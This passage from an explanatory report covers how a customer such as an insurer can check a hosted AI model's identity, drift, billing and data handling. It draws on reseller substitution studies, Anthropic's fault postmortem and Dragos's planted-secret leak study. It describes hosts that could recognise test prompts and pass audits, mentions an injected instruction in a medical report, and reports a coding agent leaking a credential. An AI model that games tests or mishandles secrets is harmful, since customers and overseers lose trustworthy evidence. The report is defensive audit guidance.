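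Of the 24 endpoints tested, 11 failed the fingerprint test. Two of these were sold as GPT-5, but their answers looked most like those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. The test's reliability was checked on six endpoints set up for the purpose, three that served the advertised model and three that did not. The fingerprint test wrongly flagged the first group 3% of the time and missed the second 5% of the time. Model equality testing had a false alarm rate of 4.7% and a miss rate of 18.7%. If the 24 endpoints behaved like the six used for this check, a 3% false alarm rate would explain fewer than one of the 11 failures on average.

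A benchmark score alone could have missed some of these cases. The model one reseller offered as GPT-4o mini looked like Qwen2.5-7B, which scores 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The real GPT-4o mini scores 44.6%. The gap is wider on a harder mathematics test, where Qwen2.5-7B scores 3.3% and GPT-4o mini scores 14.4%.

The opposite happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its accuracy on medical questions fell sharply at the resellers, yet the fingerprint test identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three. The resellers may have been running the right model with the wrong settings, or the test may have been wrong, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't establish the cause. Either way, an insurer that checked only the model's identity would have approved a service that got most medical questions wrong.

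### The producer's own API: only its past for comparison

A customer that buys a closed model directly from its producer has no outside reference. It can only compare today's answers with earlier ones, which can show whether the model has changed but not whether it is the model the producer claims to serve. If the producer served a weaker model from the first day and never changed it, the comparisons would show no change. The customer should therefore save its first sample during the acceptance test, when it also has a published score to check against.

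Drift tests can be very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a method that requests a single token and tracks its log-probability. The paper reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. At the paper's prices, checking one endpoint hourly would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. The method also detected changes better, with an AUROC of 0.915 compared with 0.670. But it needs log-probabilities, which many APIs don't return.

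*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to detect changes in a model using "border inputs", prompts for which two tokens are tied as the most likely next one. At a low temperature, a model answers most prompts the same way every time, even after a slight change in its weights. On a border input, the same change can shift the output from one token to the other. The method needs only the text of the answers and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones.

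Drift matters most with a pinned version, because the host has promised not to change it. With an ordinary model name, a failed drift test may just reflect an update the producer announced.

The tests differ mainly in what they need:

| Test | What it compares the service with | Size of one audit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Sample answers from a reference, or from the service's past | About 250 answers from each side | Reacts to changed prompts and settings |
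| KBF | Stable answers from the producer's API | 105–681 questions in the main study | Needs new questions for each model version |
| One-word answers (Bruckner) | Answers from a trusted endpoint | About 120 to 600 questions | Excludes models that always reason |
| Ventor-QTest | Probabilities from a trusted API | 600 one-word answers, plus 20 long ones | Can't identify the cause of a difference |
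| IRIS | Answers from the claimed model and likely substitutes | 80 questions in the main commercial test | Struggles with closely related models |
| Border inputs | The service's own past answers | A small number of tokens | Shows only drift |

### How many probes it takes

A host might send only some requests to another model. Suppose it diverts 2% of them at random, and each probe (a test question) recognises the other model perfectly whenever it reaches it. The chance that 100 probes all miss the diversion is

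0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

It takes 149 probes to bring this below 5%. The insurer could send five a day and reach that number in a month.

Real probes are less reliable. If the substitute gives itself away in a fraction q of its answers, and the host diverts a fraction ε of requests (not the ε in the contract), the number of probes needed to keep the chance of a miss below δ is about

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq).

With q = 0.5, that doubles the requirement to about 300 probes. The formula comes from the IRIS paper and assumes that one suspicious answer is enough to fail a host, which works only if the right model almost never gives one. If it did so 1% of the time, an honest host would have a 78% chance of failing a test of 149 probes.

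The customer then has to count suspicious answers instead. In 1,000 probes, an honest host would produce about 10. A host that diverted 2% of requests to a model with q = 0.5 would produce about 20. A customer that raised the alarm at 16 would catch the diversion roughly four times in five and accuse an honest host about one time in 20. Imperfect probes therefore raise the number of probes needed from 149 to about 1,000.

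Published work has mostly tested for much larger diversions. With 80 questions, IRIS detected a 30% diversion 85% of the time on average, excluding 54 of 272 model pairs that were too hard to tell apart. KBF reached 95% detection only when the host diverted 15–55% of requests, depending on the models. Both methods would probably fail to detect a 2% diversion.

The problem with frequent testing is false alarms. If a service never changes, a daily test at the 1% significance level would still raise an average of 365 × 0.01 ≈ 3.7 false alarms a year, with a 97% chance of at least one. The insurer could repeat each failed test with fresh samples and act only if the repeat also fails. If the two tests are independent, this reduces false alarms to about one every 27 years. But a test that catches a real change 80% of the time would catch it on both attempts only 64% of the time, although a lasting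 change could still be caught the next day.

### Three faults at Anthropic

A service can get worse without anybody cheating. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described three faults that had degraded some of Claude's answers since early August.

The first fault began on 5 August and sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. A routine change on 29 August in how the company balanced its traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Another fault, from 25 August, occasionally made very unlikely tokens likely, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. The last fault was a bug in the compiler for Google's chips that sometimes dropped the most probable token. A workaround had hidden this bug, and engineers removed the workaround because they thought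 they had fixed the underlying problem.

Anthropic says that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders have only its word for this, but the faults are consistent with the claim. One of them inserted Thai characters into English answers, which is unlikely to have been a way to save money. None of the faults, as Anthropic describes them, involved swapping in a different model, so a check of the weights might well have passed throughout.

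Anthropic, the producer, was slow to notice the problem even though it had full access to its own machines. Users were complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't start investigating until late that month. Its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. According to its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic had found the causes and put fixes or workarounds in place by 12 September.

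When the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a customer sending 100 probes would have had a 45% chance of missing it, even if every affected probe revealed the fault. At 16%, 18 such probes would have given a 95% chance of catching it. On Amazon Bedrock, the fault peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, so the same chance would have required about 1,660 probes. At that rate, an insurer with 200 applications a day on Bedrock would have had about one affected draft every three days, too few for anyone to see a pattern.

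These figures assume that each request has the same independent chance of going wrong. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-ups probably went there too. If every probe in a session goes to the same server, 100 probes in that session provide no more information about routing than one. With 2% of sessions affected, all 100 would miss the fault 98% of the time. Customers should spread their probes over separate sessions and different times of day.

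A fault like this can look the same from outside as a deliberate downgrade, so a failed test is a good reason to ask the host for an explanation, but not to accuse it of fraud.

### Hosts that recognise the test

All these tests assume that the host treats test questions like any others. A host that can recognise them can answer them with the right model and send everything else to a cheaper one. The host will then pass the test no matter how many questions the customer asks. Someone could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one on known test questions.

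Customers can make it harder for a provider to recognize test questions. KBF generates new questions for each audit if necessary and can reword them, and Bruckner suggests rephrasing the prompts and mixing them with normal traffic. Wu and colleagues caution that even a new, secret question may look like a test when it arrives.

The insurer has an advantage because its best test questions are insurance applications. A made-up application in the usual format, sent at a normal time from the usual account, is hard to tell from a real one. If the host ran the right model on everything that looked like an application, the insurer's real applications would also get the model it paid for.

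### Hidden tokens on the bill

None of these tests can check the billing condition. Many models generate reasoning that the customer pays for but never sees, and according to research cited by Zhou and colleagues, these hidden tokens often outnumber those in the answer by more than ten to one. The customer can count only the tokens in the answer and has to rely on the host's count for the rest.

Suppose each of the insurer's drafts has 1,000 visible tokens and 10,000 hidden ones, and the host overstates the hidden count by 10%. Over 50,000 applications a year, the insurer pays for 50 million tokens that the model never generated. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million, the overcharge is $500. The insurer would be unlikely to investigate such a small sum, but a host with 10,000 customers of that size would collect $5 million a year.

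Bruckner found that some leading chat models used about 40 to 60 tokens for a one-word answer and showed no reasoning. They may well have produced hidden reasoning, but a customer couldn't check that. The insurer can at least record the billed token count for the same test prompts every month. A sudden jump would show that something had changed, but these records wouldn't reveal a count that had been too high from the start.

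## Choosing controls when evidence is missing

The insurer will never have all the evidence it wants about Halden 3's training, the weights its host has loaded or the tokens on its bill. It still has to decide whether to use the model, and for what.

### From a missing record to a decision

The same seven steps work for any gap:

1. State the decision that the evidence should support. "We need to know more about Halden 3" is too vague to act on. "May underwriters rely on its summary of blood tests when they price a policy?" is a question somebody can answer.
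2. Name the missing record exactly, for example "a report signed by the host's hardware that includes a hash of the loaded weights".
3. Ask the company that could create the record, in writing and with a deadline. Producers that signed the EU's Code normally have 14 days to reply, but the Code doesn't bind a separate host.
4. File the reply. If the company refuses, record the date, the exact request and any reason it gave. A refusal doesn't show that the company's claim is false, but it lets the insurer show a regulator that it asked.
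5. Estimate the harm if the claim is false. Multiply the number of decisions affected before anyone notices by the share that would go wrong and the cost of each.
6. Restrict the use, add a compensating control, switch supplier or accept the risk.
7. Name one person who owns the decision, and set a review date.

The estimate in step 5 is often the deciding factor. Suppose the host replaced Halden 3 with a model that made serious errors in 6% of drafts instead of 1%. If nobody noticed for a month, the weaker model would add 200 serious errors to 4,000 drafts, and underwriters who caught 80% of errors would miss 40 of them. With a daily drift test that detects and confirms such a change 64% of the time, the insurer would find out after about a day and a half on average. By then there would be about 16 extra errors, and the underwriters would have missed three. The test is well worth its small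 cost, even though it can't identify the replacement.

Acceptances should expire, because an open-ended one can easily stay in force after the manager who signed it has left. The procedure also shouldn't take long when little is at stake. A team that uses Halden 3 to tidy up meeting notes could go through the steps in ten minutes and accept every gap.

### Controls for each gap

| Missing evidence | Useful controls | What they can't repair |
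|---|---|---|
| Training lineage | Warranties, indemnities and limits on use | The customer still doesn't know what the data contained |
| Capability evaluations | Local tests, human review and narrow permissions | Failures too rare for the tests, or that reviewers also miss |
| Identity of the model | A pinned version, drift tests and direct purchase | A wrong model served from the first day |
| Warning of changes | Notice periods and a tested fallback | The loss of the old model |
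| Proof of data handling | Less data in each prompt, and planted decoys | Copies that somebody has already made |

A warranty is a promise that a stated fact is true, and an indemnity is a promise to cover certain losses. The insurer could ask the producer to warrant that it had the right to use its training data, and to indemnify customers against copyright claims. If a publisher then sued the insurer, the producer would pay. But the insurer still wouldn't know whether the data contained too few older women, which matters more to its applicants.

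These promises may also be worth less than they appear, because software vendors often cap their liability at about a year's fees. At the hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens and 11,000 tokens per draft, the insurer pays about $5,500 a year for Halden 3's output, and one lawsuit could easily cost more. The insurer should ask the producer to lift the cap for false statements about the model's origin or version. A customer that spends so little has little bargaining power, so it might do better to negotiate through a trade association.

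Narrow permissions limit the damage from failures that no test has found. The insurer can let Halden 3 read one application at a time and write to one draft field, with no access to email, prices or other files. An applicant who hid an instruction in a medical report could then spoil one draft but couldn't make the model approve a policy.

Buying directly from the producer avoids the resellers, where Zhang and colleagues found the suspected substitutions. But the insurer would have to send the producer its applicants' medical files, which its current cloud platform doesn't let the producer see. Privacy is probably the stronger consideration for this insurer, and it favors staying with the cloud platform.

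### Two million planted secrets

Many hosts offer zero data retention (ZDR). On OpenRouter, this means a host doesn't routinely store prompts or answers after processing them. Customers can't see whether a host has stored anything, so they usually have to trust the host's claim.

In November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos showed how often that goes wrong. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes how the company planted decoys in about two million prompts to AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and working credentials, including keys to empty AWS accounts (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). Nobody had a legitimate reason to use the keys, so any use meant somebody had read the prompt.

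Three hosting companies didn't know that attackers had broken in until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, the attackers copied every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, and they tried some of the keys within hours. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the requests stolen from the other two companies included some marked ZDR. Moore said such privacy flags don't help when an attacker is already inside a company's systems.

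Other hosts read prompts without any break-in. Systems at one Chinese AI laboratory opened links from more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR or "no data collection". MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR ones, and automatically opened some of those links. It has disabled this mechanism wherever it found it, and says it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties, apart from the links. If that explanation is right, a security team doing its routine work broke a promise that customers had relied on.

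OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) set out the company's response on 22 November. OpenRouter dropped three hosts, removed 125 endpoints from ZDR eligibility and notified customers who might be affected. It removed some of the endpoints only as a precaution, so some of the 125 may have complied with ZDR. Dragos found no breach of OpenRouter itself, but the endpoints had kept their ZDR label until an outsider's test gave OpenRouter a reason to withdraw it. OpenRouter is now adapting the test for regular use and wants each endpoint validated before it restores the label.

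A promise not to train on customers' data wouldn't have prevented every leak either. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the host Together AI had collected samples of prompts, with authorization, for software testing. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential by mistake, and an intruder used it to download the samples. The insurer should therefore ask its host whether anyone copies prompts for testing, and where the copies go.

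Protected hardware can also fail. On 8 November, an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that NEAR AI uses to run models. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on one server, including those in confidential mode. A signed report that the server was running the approved version of SGLang could have been accurate without helping, because the flaw was in SGLang itself.

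The insurer can copy Dragos's method by putting a unique link to an invented clinic's results page in its made-up applications. If somebody opens the link, the insurer has a good reason to question the host. If nobody does, it has learned little. Suppose a thief copies one request in 1,000 and the insurer plants one decoy a day. The chance that the thief copies at least one decoy in a year is

1 − 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 31%,

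and the thief would then have to open the link. A host that stored every prompt and never opened a link would pass indefinitely.

Sending less data is more reliable. Halden 3 can read a blood test without the applicant's name, address or policy number. Dragos also advises customers to choose their hosts themselves, to check that privacy settings change where requests go, and to avoid marketplaces where resellers can log prompts. To exclude hosts that keep data on OpenRouter, the customer has to change `provider.data_collection` from "allow" to "deny". Turning off training in the account settings doesn't exclude them.

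### What hosts promise about versions

Hosts publish their rules for retiring models. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, while Anthropic, in *Model deprecations*, promises at least 60 days for publicly released ones.

| Term | OpenAI's API | Platforms that Anthropic runs |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months; three for specialised variants; sometimes only two weeks for previews | 60 days |
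| Stated exceptions | Safety or compliance concerns | None |
| Recent example | GPT-5: six months, ending 11 December 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
| How customers find out | Email, documentation and a date in the API | Documentation, plus email for customers of Anthropic's own API |
| After retirement | Dedicated capacity "in some cases" | Anthropic keeps the weights, but customers can't use them |

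Customers can get less notice than OpenAI's general rule provides. On 14 October, OpenAI announced that it would shut down dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January, three months later. A customer on OpenAI's forum complained that this was "without required notice". OpenAI may classify these models differently or be relying on its exception, but its list of retirements doesn't explain the shorter period.

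A model's retirement date also depends on the platform, so the insurer should get the date from the company that hosts its model. Anthropic's dates apply to its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and the version on Google Cloud that Anthropic manages. Amazon Bedrock and the Google Cloud version that Google manages have their own dates. DigitalOcean, a cloud company that resells models, warns that it may change its usual notice periods to match the producer's schedule.

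Sixty days would be tight, because grading 300 drafts takes about 100 hours and the insurer may also have to rewrite its prompts, test again and get approval. It should test a second model now, which would cost about $5,000 more in underwriters' time, and repeat the test whenever that model changes. A fallback from another producer would also help if Halden 3's producer failed, but the insurer would need a separate set of documents for it.

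A retirement date doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same until then. OpenAI lists dated names such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` beside the general name `gpt-5`, and a customer that wants a pinned version should use the dated one. Anthropic's newer names, such as `claude-opus-5-5`, contain no date. Before relying on such a name, a customer should ask for written confirmation that the weights behind it won't change.

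Even a pinned model can become harder to test if the interface changes. The latest version of Anthropic's API no longer accepts a temperature setting, and earlier API versions reject any value but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. A customer therefore can't repeat an old low-temperature test on those models, or use a drift test that requires a low temperature.

The retirement rules don't cover audit rights or liability, which customers have to settle in the main contract. A full right to inspect the host's machines is unrealistic for a small customer. The insurer has a better chance of getting the host's latest independent audit report, answers to follow-up questions about it, and prompt notice of any change to the weights, hidden prompt or filters. It should also ask for a right to leave without penalty if the host breaks one of these promises, which wouldn't affect a host that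 keeps them.

### The insurer's own file

The insurer should assume that it will one day have to explain a decision without help from the producer or the host. Its file should contain:

- dated copies of the producer's documents, the contract and the retirement terms, each with a hash
- the exact model identifier, host, region, settings and prompt version, with the dates on which each changed
- a log of every request, with the full prompt, the answer, the time, the billed tokens and any request number from the host
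- the underwriter's decision, and what the underwriter changed in the draft
- test cases, answers and grades
- approvals, with the evidence that each one relied on
- exceptions, including refused requests and accepted gaps, with their owners and expiry dates

A year's prompts and drafts would take only a gigabyte or two as plain text. The insurer can hash the log at the end of each day and send the hash to an outside timestamping service, so it can later show that nobody has edited the log since.

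The insurer needs its logs for much longer than the AI Act's six-month minimum, but EU data protection law doesn't allow a company to keep medical data longer than necessary. The insurer can keep the model documents, settings and summary results for ten years, because they contain no medical records. It should encrypt the prompts and drafts, let only a few people open them, and delete each one when the applicant can no longer sue. It can't delete rejected applicants' files first, because those applicants are the most likely to complain.

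The host's copy isn't a dependable backup, and the host may change its retention terms. Anthropic announced that it would require 30 days' retention for its most capable models because it considers this essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's customers need prior approval for zero retention. *Our commitment to zero data retention* explains that, even then, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. An insurer that sends medical photographs of children should plan for a filter flagging one by mistake.

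Zero retention by the host protects applicants, but it also removes the only other record that could confirm the insurer's log of what the model wrote. The host could solve this problem by signing each exchange before deleting it, since the insurer would keep the signature.

A log can't show what a retired model would have written for a different application. Suppose a rejected applicant aged 61 claims that Halden 3 would have treated a 40-year-old with the same history more favourably. The log contains the draft for the 61-year-old, but only the model could produce the draft for the 40-year-old. The insurer should run such comparisons while the model is still available, changing the age or sex in a few hundred applications and saving the drafts for both the original and changed versions. The insurer can't anticipate every question, so it should also ask the producer to preserve the weights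 and run them again if a court requires it.

### What the insurer may do with Halden 3

The insurer found no serious errors in its 300 test cases, but that result is still consistent with up to 500 serious errors a year in 50,000 applications. If underwriters catch 80% of them, up to 100 remain.

The 80% catch rate needs evidence too. The insurer could plant known errors in 50 drafts without warning the underwriters, and remove any they missed before those errors affected an applicant. If the underwriters caught 40, their true catch rate could be from about 66% to 90%. At 66%, up to 170 errors would remain.

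Underwriters working alone also make mistakes, so they are the natural comparison, but the insurer can't measure the difference in error rates in any reasonable time. To tell 150 serious errors a year from 100, it would need about 39,000 decisions made with the model and 39,000 made without it, and someone would have to check them all. It therefore has to decide mainly by asking whom each kind of error would harm and whether anyone could correct it.

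| Use | Decision | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Letters asking for missing documents | Proceed | A member of staff reads each letter |
| Drafts that lead to cover on standard terms | Proceed | An underwriter checks the draft against the medical records |
| Drafts that lead to a refusal or a higher price | Proceed with extra review | Another underwriter assesses the records without seeing the draft |
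| Applications with scanned laboratory tables | Wait | Underwriters work without the model until it passes a separate test |
| Decisions that no underwriter reviews | Refuse | None |

The insurer pays for errors that lead it to offer cover too cheaply, but a person refused because of an error may go without health cover. If half of the 100 remaining errors are mistaken refusals, an independent review that caught 80% of those would reduce them from 50 to 10.

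If 5,000 applications a year lead to a refusal or a higher price, and each extra review takes 20 minutes at $50 an hour, the reviews cost about $83,000 a year, or 15 times the bill for the model's output. That is about $2,100 for each error prevented if the number of errors is at the upper bound, and about $21,000 if it is a tenth of that. This still seems worth paying when someone's health cover depends on it, and an insurer that disagrees should reconsider whether the model saves it money.

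Applications with scanned laboratory tables have to be excluded for now, because finding no errors in the 30 in the main test is still consistent with up to 475 errors in 5,000 such applications a year. Excluding them removes the one weakness the producer has disclosed, but it doesn't improve the overall bound on errors, since the other 270 test cases still allow almost 500 errors in the remaining 45,000 applications.

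Because the insurer has no proof of the model's identity, it relies on a pinned version, the medical questions it ran before signing and made-up applications it runs every day. If a drift test fails twice, underwriters stop using the drafts until the host explains the change or the insurer has tested the model again. The insurer's tests would probably miss a host that diverts only a few requests, and the insurer accepts that risk.

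The head of underwriting owns the decision and reviews it on 1 March 2027, or earlier if the host announces a retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 a year after the date in its name, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months. If Halden 3 follows that pattern, its host would retire it between March and July 2027, before the high-risk rules apply in December. The insurer will probably be using a successor by then, which it hasn't tested yet.

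### Running open weights instead

The insurer could avoid several of these problems by running an open-weight model on its own machines. It could check the files against the producer's signature, control every prompt and filter, and keep medical records away from outside hosts. Nobody could change or retire the model without the insurer's agreement. If the rejected applicant sued in 2031, the insurer could load the same weights and produce the missing comparison.

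It would gain much less evidence about training, because most open models have poor lineage records and the AI Act exempts many of their producers.

The open model might also be worse at the work. If it made serious errors in 2% of drafts and review caught 80% of them, 200 errors a year would remain, twice the upper limit for Halden 3. Better records wouldn't help applicants if the decisions were worse. The insurer should test the open model on the same 300 cases before it considers anything else.

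The cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list for self-hosting, Nvidia's DGX Spark, costs $6,950. Two of them, one as a spare, would cost as much as two and a half years of Halden 3's output. They might also be too slow, since 200 applications a day at 11,000 tokens per draft come to 2.2 million tokens, or about 76 per second over an eight-hour day. Staff would probably cost far more than the machines. Even one engineer spending a quarter of their time on the system, at an invented salary of $120,000, would cost $30,000 a year.

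Besides recording which files it loaded, the insurer would have to back up the weights, control who could access the machines and fix security flaws quickly. An insurer that used SGLang would have had to deal with November's flaw itself. The insurer could rent machines from a cloud company instead of buying them, but it would still have to maintain the software, and the cloud company might be able to read the data unless the machines had hardware protection.

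Dragos concludes that self-hosting makes sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work. Medical underwriting is sensitive enough to qualify, but this insurer has good reason to keep Halden 3 while the open model makes more mistakes. An open model would be more useful as the insurer's fallback. If it passed the 300 cases, the insurer could store the weights, rehearse the switch twice a year on rented machines, and have a replacement ready if the host gave only 60 days' notice.
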